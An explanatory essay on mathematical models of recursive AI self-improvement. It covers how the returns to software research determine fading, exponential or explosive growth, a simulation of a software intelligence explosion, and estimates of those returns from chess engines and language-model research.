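# Which conclusions about recursive AI self-improvement depend on exact parameter values

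## The feedback model and three ways a result can depend on a number

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. The term covers both a chatbot that helps an engineer write training code and a laboratory with no human staff. Different mathematical models of the process predict a speed-up that fades, steady exponential progress, or growth so fast that the equations reach infinity at a finite date. Much of the disagreement results from using different values for a few numbers, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For some of these numbers, what mainly matters is whether they are above or below a particular value.

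The idea is usually traced to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building machines than its predecessor.

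### Why a feedback loop need not accelerate

"Better than its predecessor" doesn't specify how much better or how soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to two links in the loop that can fail. A system that does better on general tasks may be no better at the research tasks that hold development back, and more research output may not yield a better system. Even if both links hold, the loop alone doesn't determine a growth law. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) observes that older technologies contain the same kind of loop, since better chips power better chip-design tools.

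Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the condition with a numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1%. Once inputs reach 400, growing by 1% takes four new units, which requires an output of 40. If output has risen to 80, the system reinvests eight units and growth doubles to 2%. If output has reached only 30, the system reinvests three units, which is more than before, but growth slows to 0.75%.

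Forethought's example of the accelerating case is human population growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways of farming, so doubling the number of people more than doubled the food. The question for AI is whether doubling the research input has a similar effect.

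### The law of motion

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields. Most recent models start from this equation:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. The duplication exponent λ covers the cost of working in parallel. With λ at one, twice the effort gives twice the pace. With λ at 0.5 it gives only 41% more, because researchers repeat each other's work and get in each other's way. The difficulty exponent β covers the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and its role is easier to see once both sides are divided by A:

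growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

If β equals one, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces. For any positive β, a research staff of fixed size produces slower percentage growth as A rises.

Now let AI do the research. The total amount of AI labour is the stock of chips, C, multiplied by the work each chip yields, so R = C·A. Substituting this gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

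growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). A 1% rise in A enlarges the AI workforce by 1%, which raises the growth rate by about λ percent, while the greater difficulty of the remaining ideas lowers it by about β percent. The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. The usual way to compare them is the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to software research.

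With r below one, the growth rate of A falls as A rises, but in the equation A never stops growing. With λ at 0.5 and β at one, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time, without any ceiling. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, notes that economists have sometimes wrongly assumed that a level must stop rising if its growth rate falls to zero.

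With r exactly one, the two effects cancel and A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

If r is above one, growth is superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising. Superexponential growth on a fixed stock of chips is a software intelligence explosion. In this equation it also leads to a singularity, a date at which A becomes infinite, because each doubling of A takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes nine tenths as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. Something outside the model has to change the growth before that date.

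The ratio r can also be measured before AI does any research. If human research effort grows by a steady n percent a year, the growth rate of A settles at λn/β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort. Cumulative effort doubles at the same pace on this path, so r is also described as "doublings of output per doubling of cumulative input". Forethought estimates that r is around one for software, which is close to the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth.

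Much depends on the substitution R = C·A, which removes human researchers, ignores the computing power that experiments need, and treats more AI labour as a replacement for better AI labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to the last of these because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind the early GPT models, which the paper finds implausible. It therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Ord also notices that A measures efficiency and not intelligence, and calls the result a "labour explosion", but he treats it as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its intelligence. The model overstates what additional labour can do if quantity cannot make up for talent, and it leaves out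 a source of growth if AI's talent is also improving.

### Where the equation comes from

Economists developed the equation, in which A is the stock of ideas, to explain steady growth in whole countries. Paul Romer's 1990 model set λ to one and the exponent on A to exactly one, which means β = 0. Ideas then never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth forever. Two other leading theories of the period, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, relied on essentially the same assumption.

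But the number of researchers has not been constant. Jones (1995) compared the number of scientists and engineers in research, which had grown exponentially, with economic growth rates, which showed no trend. In a later survey of the field, Jones reported that research effort in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993, while American income per person kept growing at close to 1.8% a year, as it had since 1870. With β at zero and λ at one, an eightfold rise in research should have multiplied the growth rate by eight. Even with λ at 0.5, the growth rate should have nearly tripled.

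Jones also objected that the exact value of the exponent lacked justification. There are arguments that past discoveries make new ones harder and arguments that they make them easier, but the survey finds "little in the way of intuition or evidence" for the claim that they help by exactly the amount that makes the exponent one. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already proposed a version of Romer's model that allows β to be positive. When β is positive, long-run growth depends on research effort that keeps growing, which in Jones's account means a growing population.

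This dispute matters for AI because Romer's β = 0 makes r infinite in the AI loop, so any positive λ produces a singularity and there is nothing left to estimate. Jones's positive β leaves the question open. That is also why his model could become the standard starting point for work on intelligence explosions, even though it made explosive growth harder to get with human researchers. AI researchers, unlike people, multiply whenever A rises, so the model can still produce explosive growth with them.

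### Does every model need an exact value?

Economists tried to repair the Romer approach by letting the number of products grow with the population, so that the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this requires two exact conditions instead of one: the exponent on A must still equal one, and the variety of products must grow in exact proportion to the population. If variety grows more slowly, a larger population again means faster growth. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per product falls and growth again depends on population growth.

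Jones's own model also has an exact condition, as Jones acknowledges. Sustained exponential growth always requires some quantity to grow in direct proportion to itself. In Jones's model that quantity is population, which Jones defends in the survey as the least objectionable candidate because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Robert Solow, another growth theorist, objected that birth rates can depend on how large the population already is. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) defended the other camp, arguing that innovation-based growth theory is more general than its knife-edge assumption suggests.

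Growiec then proved that the same problem arises for any smooth growth pattern chosen in advance, whether exponential, S-shaped or faster than exponential. The models that reproduce the pattern exactly form a set with no interior, so every model that fits has others arbitrarily close to it that do not. The proof adds a tiny constant to the model's equation, after which the chosen path no longer solves it. A second theorem covers any model whose growth is unbounded but never reaches infinity at a finite date. Adding a suitable term to such a model, even an arbitrarily small one, produces a singularity if the term's sign is positive and a ceiling if it is negative.

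The theorem does not establish whether anything like the extra term operates in the world. The term is chosen to disrupt the model, for instance by growing with the square of the quantity in question. Growiec offers three possible readings without choosing among them. Perhaps only finite stretches of time matter. Perhaps requiring exact conditions is a poor reason to criticise a model, since every model of this kind does so. Or perhaps fitting models to large-scale patterns is a mistake, and economists should build them up from data on individual behaviour. Growiec adds that nobody knows whether the divergence would appear in 5 years or 555.

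The first reading seems the most useful for AI, because these models are meant to describe only a limited stretch of progress. The length of that stretch therefore matters. Jones grants that the evidence does not rule out an exponent of 0.95 instead of 1, which corresponds to β = 0.05. With a fixed research staff, the growth rate would then drop by about 3% each time A doubled. Nobody could distinguish this from Romer's constant growth over one or two doublings, but after ten the growth rate would have fallen by 29%.

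### Knife-edge, threshold and gradual dependence

A conclusion can depend on a parameter in three ways, and forecasts of AI progress contain examples of each.

A knife-edge result holds only at one exact parameter value. When λ is 0.5, the AI loop gives steady exponential growth only if β is also 0.5. If β is 0.51, growth slows over time, and if β is 0.49, growth ends in a singularity. No measurement could establish that a parameter has exactly the required value, so a forecast of permanently steady growth from this loop needs an independent reason why the two exponents would be equal.

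A threshold result holds on one side of a value and fails on the other. With λ still at 0.5, A reaches infinity at a finite date when β is 0.3 or 0.4, but not when β is 0.6. A rough estimate can be enough if the whole plausible range lies on one side of the threshold. Several models that differ in their details produce a threshold of this kind. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that improvements weaken from one cycle to the next when the ratio is below one.

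Gradual dependence means that a small change in the parameter makes a small change in the answer. For example, with λ at 0.5, doubling the stock of chips, C, raises the growth rate at any given level of A by 41%. It doesn't change r, so a one-off increase in chips changes the speed of events but cannot turn a fading process into an explosive one.

Each label describes how a particular conclusion depends on a particular parameter. For example, whether a singularity occurs depends on which side of a threshold β falls, while next year's growth rate changes gradually with β. Two worlds on opposite sides of the threshold can look alike for some time.

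### The same letters in other papers

Anyone who compares the original papers will find r, β and φ doing several jobs.

| Work | Its symbol | Equivalent or meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | r | λ/β, the returns to software research |
| Ord | r | 1+λ−β, the whole exponent on A in the AI loop |
| Jones | φ | 1−β |
| Jones, on product variety | β | How fast variety grows with population; unrelated to the difficulty exponent |
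| *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* | R with the subscript AI | A ratio of feedback to difficulty; unrelated to research effort |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who estimated how well computing power substitutes for AI researchers, also write φ for 1−β.

Ord's r and the ratio λ/β cross one at the same point, so they always indicate the same regime, but elsewhere their values can differ widely. When λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the ratio is 1.5 and r is 1.1. Raising λ to 0.9 and β to 0.6 leaves the ratio at 1.5 but increases r to 1.3. The second case accelerates more sharply because acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents, which the ratio alone does not give.

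Conditions stated without λ need the most care. They set λ to one, so r becomes 1/β and the condition for acceleration becomes β < 1. This is harmless as long as the estimate of β comes from a model that also sets λ to one. But if λ is really 0.6 and β is 0.8, the shortcut gives an r of 1.25, which implies an explosion, when the correct value is 0.75 and progress fades.

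## Returns to software research above, at and below one

Whether A ever becomes infinite depends on how it grows once it is very large. Most forecasts are about something nearer, such as how long AI software takes to become a thousand times as efficient. Both can be calculated from the same equation, but r affects the two answers very differently.

### The time to reach a given gain

With a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Let a stand for that exponent, g0 for the growth rate at the start, and M for the multiple of the starting efficiency that A has reached. Since β = λ/r:

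a = λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

growth rate of A = g0·M^a

The waiting time follows from cutting the climb into tiny steps. Each step takes its percentage gain divided by the growth rate at that point, and adding up the steps gives the total. Ord writes out this sum for any growth law. For the power law above it comes to:

T = (1 − M^(−a)) / (a·g0)

If a is positive, M^(−a) shrinks towards zero as M grows, so T approaches 1/(a·g0), which is the date of the singularity. If a is negative, T increases without limit. At r = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, but growth is exponential and T is ln M / g0.

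The table uses λ = 0.5 and a starting pace at which A would double in one month, so g0 is 0.693 per month.

| r | Time to 1,000 times the starting A | Time to a trillion times | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 months | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 1.1 | 8.6 months | 23 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 40 months | never |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 95 months | never |
| 0.7 | 23 months | about 210 years | never |
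| 0.5 | 88 months | about 240,000 years | never |

Lowering r from 1.1 to 0.9 removes the singularity and delays the thousandfold gain by three and a half months. Lowering r from 1.01 to 0.99 also removes the singularity, but delays the thousandfold gain by only about ten days.

The singularity is 24 years away at r = 1.01 and 240 years away at r = 1.001. The wait grows without limit as r falls to one, so the abrupt change at the threshold happens infinitely far in the future.

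This reassurance is limited to moderate gains and values of r near one. When a is small, the waiting time is approximately (ln M / g0)·(1 − a·ln M / 2). For a thousandfold gain, ln M is 6.9, so at r = 1.1, where a is 0.045, the correction is about 16%. For a trillionfold gain, ln M is four times as large and the correction is no longer small, which is why the third column of the table varies so much more than the second. A large fall in r matters even for a thousandfold gain, which takes more than seven years at r = 0.5.

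"Doubling time" can mean the time a doubling would take at the starting pace or the time the first doubling actually takes. The table uses the first meaning, with a doubling time of one month. At r = 3 growth speeds up during that month, so the first doubling takes 27 days. If the first doubling took a full month, the thousandfold gain would take 4.4 months instead of 3.9. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out the same ambiguity in a model with a 4.5-month doubling time, where the choice of meaning changes the model's time to singularity from 16.65 months to 19.

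### The same r at different speeds

The formula depends on r only through a = λ(1 − 1/r), so λ scales the effect of any departure from r = 1. At r = 3, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lengthens the time to a thousandfold gain from 3.9 months to 8. A world with r = 3 and λ = 0.1 follows the same path as one with r ≈ 1.15 and λ = 0.5, if both start at the same pace.

Below the threshold, a low λ shortens the wait. At r = 0.5, the same change cuts it from 88 months to 14. For a given r, a small λ implies a small β, so extra AI labour speeds up progress only slightly and the greater difficulty of later ideas slows it only slightly. Both cases therefore move towards the ten months that steady exponential growth would take.

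### Claims that do depend on the threshold

Forecasts of acceleration are more sensitive to exact parameter values than forecasts of a finite gain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and a is 0.39. A λ above one means that parallel researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

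Li and colleagues calculate that the singularity arrives at 19 months in the same example. The two dates are close because, when r is above one, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining before the singularity, so growth always becomes ten times faster when nine tenths of the wait is over. A forecast of when growth will be ten times faster is therefore in effect a forecast of the singularity date, and is just as sensitive to r.

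Raising β from 1.01 to 1.30 in this example lowers r to 1.08. The pace then takes five years to increase tenfold instead of 17 months. The thousandfold gain in A is delayed less, from 18 months to 34. If β rises past 1.40, the pace never increases.

Averaging over the uncertainty in a makes the problem worse. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the starting pace is the one in the table, and a is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1/3, which corresponds to r between 1 and 3. The median time to a singularity is then under nine months. But there is a 3.6% chance that it takes more than ten years and a 0.36% chance that it takes more than a hundred. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, so the model has no expected singularity date to report. Li and colleagues prove that the average is infinite whenever values of a just above zero are this likely. The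 thousandfold gain takes less than ten months for every value of a in this range.

Even if we knew r exactly, the date of the singularity would be uncertain. Li and colleagues model discoveries that arrive at random instead of smooth progress. The threshold is still r = 1, but with the worked example's values and discoveries that each double A, nine in ten histories reach the singularity between about 10 and 32 months.

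Their model also suggests how hard it would be to tell which side of the threshold the world is on. They derive how many discoveries an ideal observer, who knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration, needs to see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. If each discovery doubles A and the error rate is 5%, the observer needs eight or nine discoveries at r = 3 and λ = 0.5, and so would know before the thousandfold gain was complete. At r = 1.1 the observer needs 32, by which time A has risen four billionfold. Smaller discoveries carry more information per doubling, but if each raises A by 5%, the observer still needs about 13 doublings at r = 1.1, which is past the thousandfold mark.

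### A model with a jump at the start and a ceiling at the end

All the times in the first table are inversely proportional to the starting pace, g0, so doubling g0 halves them. The starting pace may differ from today's, because the amount of research labour may jump when AI takes over research, and the pace would jump with it. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below one, when AI runs into computational and physical limits.

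*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds both features into one simulation. The simulation starts when a company deploys AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. Computing power stays fixed from then on, so the result is conservative if companies keep buying chips.

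Research effort in their model combines AI labour, L, with computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

This form sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at one, which is a contested choice. L is proportional to A, so a 1% rise in A raises research effort by α percent and the pace of research by λα percent. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and define r as λα/β. Their r has the same threshold as λ/β in the simple loop, but the factor α lowers it to account for the experiments that labour cannot replace. With their central values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, whereas λ/β would be 2.4.

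They measure A in units of labour, so a doubling of A is any improvement worth as much to research as doubling the number of AI copies. They assume that A has recently doubled every three months and that software and computing power have each supplied half of all AI progress. A "year of AI progress" therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings of A.

The simulation then repeats a few steps:

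1. Divide three months by the initial speed-up to get the first doubling time.
2. Double A and move the clock forward by the current doubling time.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), which shortens it if r is above one and lengthens it if r is below one.
4. Subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero when A reaches its ceiling, and return to step 2.

Under this rule, r stays above one for only part of the way to the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to one after a sixth of the available doublings, and if it starts at 3.6, it does so after 72% of them. Davidson and Houlden have no evidence for a straight-line decline in particular. They say that returns could worsen while A is still far from the ceiling, for example if further progress needs very large experiments, or could hold up until A has almost reached it.

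#### Where the starting speed-up comes from

Davidson and Houlden estimate the speed-up in several ways. Surveys of AI researchers give factors of 10, 21 and 28, depending on the form of the question. Their own equation gives 15. Having thirty times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking thirty times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it avoids the losses from working in parallel. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the factor at 5 for an AI somewhat weaker than the one assumed here and at 417 for a stronger one.

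They use a lower value than most of these, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. Before full automation, weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and made the easiest discoveries, leaving less for later systems to find.

#### Where the ceiling comes from

The distance to the ceiling is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden start from the estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, its training is four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They widen this gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

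They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than a brain's. The largest gain, which they put at a factor of 10 to 100,000, is possible because a brain sees very little data for its size. Better data might add a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from biological constraints such as slow signals 3 to 100, and better coordination between copies 3 to 10. Multiplying the whole list gives 4 to 14 powers of ten, and they trim the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total is 6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting point, which equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace of about one power of ten a year.

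For comparison, the best historical case they cite is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. The comparison is loose because that figure measures how much less computing power developers need to reproduce an old capability, while the ceiling concerns how much capability they can get from a fixed amount of computing power.

### Results, and which input moves them

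Davidson and Houlden draw a value for each of four inputs at random, run the simulation, and repeat. The speed-up, r and p come from log-uniform distributions, in which equal ratios are equally likely, and the distance to the ceiling comes from a uniform one. The share of runs that clear each bar gives the probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
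| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to one significant figure and conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been, might be ten times as fast, and won't be thirty times as fast without a major paradigm change.

With all four inputs at their medians, the simulation produces about 4.4 years of AI progress in the first year. The first doubling takes 11 days, and the pace peaks only a third above its starting level before r falls below one. Most of the extra progress in this case comes from the initial jump, and very little from acceleration. The next table shows the results when one input at a time is set to either end of its range and the rest stay at their medians.

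| Input | Range (median) | First-year progress at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 (8) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 years | 11 years |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress | 6 to 16 (11) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

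The value of r affects the result most. With r at 3.6, the simulation uses up all 11 years of available progress and passes the ten-year mark within three months. The initial speed-up has the second-largest effect, but even its maximum of 32 doesn't produce ten years of progress by itself, because with r starting at 1.2, progress slows down long before that point.

The ceiling hardly matters in the central case, but it is decisive for the ten-year result. In 40% of the draws, the ceiling is less than ten years of progress away, which makes that result impossible. In 58% of the draws, r is above one. If a distant enough ceiling and an r above one were sufficient, the probability would be about 35%, but the reported figure is half that. It is lower because r starts falling immediately, so it has to begin well above one for progress to build up enough speed.

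The effect of p is weak partly because Davidson and Houlden sample p and r independently, so a high p comes with a high β that keeps r unchanged. They argue that historical data on inputs and outputs can be used to estimate r directly but provide much less information about the exponents behind it. If p varied with β held fixed, it would also change r and matter far more.

This model has almost no threshold at r = 1. With the other inputs at their medians, starting values of 0.9, 1 and 1.1 produce roughly 2.6, 3.1 and 3.7 years of progress in the first year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a definition of a software intelligence explosion that suits proofs better than forecasts, because it requires growth to keep accelerating as A goes to infinity. The simulation has a ceiling, so no run can meet that definition, including the runs that fit ten years of progress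 into four months.

Davidson and Houlden also try two variants. The first allows for the time needed to train each new model, which barely changes the probabilities. The second replaces the sudden jump with a boost that builds up over five years. It also starts from an earlier point, with a higher r (median 1.7) and a more distant ceiling (9 to 19 years). In this variant, the chance of three years of progress in one year is 59%, almost the same as before, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to the more generous inputs.

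### How much precision the inputs allow

Critics object that the model is far more elaborate than its evidence justifies. Several inputs are guesses, and the ceiling is the worst of them. If better data could improve learning by "at least 3X and plausibly 300X", it is hard to say why the upper figure shouldn't be 3,000 or three million. The probability distributions and percentages make the simulation look like measurement, so readers who see only the headline may overestimate how much the authors know.

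Davidson and Houlden reply that their model is only four lines long, and that most of the paper is spent estimating the inputs from as many angles as possible. Dropping the simulation would leave the same guesses in place and make their consequences harder to see. An explicit model lets others substitute their own values, and Davidson and Houlden provide an online tool for this. They call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. They accept that their range for the ceiling is too narrow to cover the real uncertainty.

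They tested how much that matters by raising the top of the range for gains beyond the human brain from 10 to 16 powers of ten. This hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one year, but it adds about ten percentage points to the chance of ten years in one and raises the chance of fifteen years in four months from about zero to about 10%. So the objection weakens the ten-year figure, and the claim that thirtyfold acceleration is out of reach, much more than it weakens the three-year figure.

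The three-year figure, 57%, has a different weakness, which is that it does little more than restate where the authors centred their guesses for the speed-up and r. If r stays at one, three years of progress in one year requires a speed-up of six, and the chosen distribution gives a 60% chance of more than that. If the speed-up is at its median of eight, the same progress requires an r of about one, and the chosen distribution gives a 58% chance of more than that. Had they centred r on 0.8 instead of 1.2, three years of progress in one would have come out as less likely than not.

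## Estimates of the returns to software research

Davidson and Houlden's forecast changes considerably when r is centred on 0.8 instead of 1.2, so the accuracy of estimates of r matters. No AI system has yet fully automated AI research, so every estimate comes from work that people did, mostly while their computing power was growing quickly.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When research effort grows steadily, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Two growth rates are therefore enough to estimate r:

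r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this to the American economy as a first check, with θ in place of δ and I in place of R. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27.

The division gives an estimate even if the two series are unrelated. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to the American data, they could not reject the hypothesis that research input has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13).

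Steady growth also makes it impossible to estimate λ and β separately. Suppose efficiency grows at 0.92 log points a year and research effort at 0.86. (A growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so doubling every year is 0.69.) Then λ = 0.3 with β = 0.28 fits the record perfectly, but so do λ = 0.6 with β = 0.56 and λ = 1.2 with β = 1.12. Only departures from steady growth could distinguish these pairs, and there are few of them. In the American data, Erdil and colleagues find a correlation of 0.974 between the logarithms of input and output, which makes 67 years of observations equivalent to about three for separating λ from β.

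So the historical record gives some evidence about which side of the threshold we are on, but very little about how sharply progress would accelerate, which depends on λ − β. In Chan and colleagues' example, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, and progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months. If λ is 0.5 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, the same speedup takes 44 months. Both versions fit the historical record about equally well.

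### What the studies found

The best data come from chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each new version improves its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent gains in computing speed, counting 100 Elo points as about one doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tests proposed changes. Their model allows for sudden jumps because a switch to neural networks in 2020 produced one. It gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

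Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by its test growth of 23% a year would have given an estimate of 2.4. The fitted exponents suggest why this method fails here. They imply a steady efficiency growth rate of only about 19% a year. An engine that starts above its steady rate loses half the excess in roughly ln 2 / (λ × annual input growth) years, which is seven or eight years for Stockfish. The record covers only eleven years, so Stockfish was probably still far from its steady rate.

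Chess is also one of the few cases where the input measure demonstrably matters (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, which would confuse cause and effect. Fishtest also counts experiments instead of people, so we can't infer from the estimate what a larger staff could do with a fixed number of tests.

Erdil and colleagues also studied four other areas: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions) and linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints). For each, they had only one output figure, an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured input by the number of people who had published relevant papers, and estimated r using Bayesian inference, which starts from an assumed distribution and updates it on the data.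 The starting distribution for r was broad, with a median of one and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The single data point narrowed it considerably, but is not enough to check whether the model fits.

The highest of the four estimates, 3.5 for SAT solvers, rests on the weakest data. Erdil and colleagues combined another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the classic two-year doubling of hardware performance to get a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, describes none of the four results as significantly above one, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate.

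Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines these results with a rougher comparison for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of 4. Forethought advises particular caution about that figure. It also argues that efficiency data leave out two kinds of progress. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. Forethought's resulting best guess for r is 1 to 4. Because all the historical progress happened while computing power was growing, it lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware.

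In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended the paper-counting method to language models, the systems most likely to do the automated research. Their median estimate of the returns is 1.89, the highest of the three areas of AI they studied.

| Area | Work | Central estimate of r | Interval | Includes one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) | Yes |
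| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) | Yes |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) | No |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) | Yes |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) | No |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | Yes |
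| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 (90%) | Yes |
| AI software, growing hardware | Forethought | none given | 1 to 4 (judgement) | At its lower end |
| AI software, fixed hardware | Forethought | none given | 0.5 to 2 (judgement) | Yes |
| AI software, fixed hardware | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (judgement) | Yes |

Most of the central estimates in the table are above one, but they aren't independent. Except for the chess interval and the three judgements, all the intervals come from the same equation, the same kind of starting distribution and the same practice of counting papers, and Ho worked on both sets. The judgements draw on those results. A shared mistake in measuring research effort would therefore shift most of the estimates in the same direction.

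The intervals also leave out uncertainty about whether the inputs and outputs are the right ones. For language models, the lower end is 1.07, so a fairly small downward correction would make the interval include 1.

### How fast is software improving?

Most estimates of A for AI measure training efficiency, which is how much less computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. The feedback loop depends on a slightly different quantity, the amount of research that a fixed stock of chips can do. Chan and colleagues note that runtime efficiency, which is how little computing power a finished model needs to run, translates most directly into the size of an AI workforce. A training gain can instead produce a better model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. If doubling training efficiency raises the amount of AI research labour by only 41%,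 then A, measured in labour, grows half as fast as the training figures suggest, and the estimate of r halves too.

The standard historical figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a decline of 0.99 log points a year.

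Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a problem with this method. The data omit some of what makes an algorithm good, and developers choose how much computing power to use partly because of these unrecorded qualities. For example, a company might choose a very large training run because its training recipe is unusually good. The resulting model performs well because of both the recipe and the computing power, but estimates based on the data attribute too much of the gain to computing power and so understate algorithmic progress. If companies with good recipes used less computing power instead, the estimates would overstate algorithmic progress. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

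#### Gains that depend on scale

A second problem is that some inventions help large models much more than small ones. Suppose an invention doubles training efficiency for every thousandfold increase in computing power. If a company then uses a thousand times as much computing power, its measured efficiency doubles without further research. The estimate of r includes this gain as a return to research, even though it came from buying chips.

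Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating to the largest training runs. They account for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which changes that depend on scale contribute a factor of 2,700. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives from these results a remaining factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years, or 0.09 log points a year.

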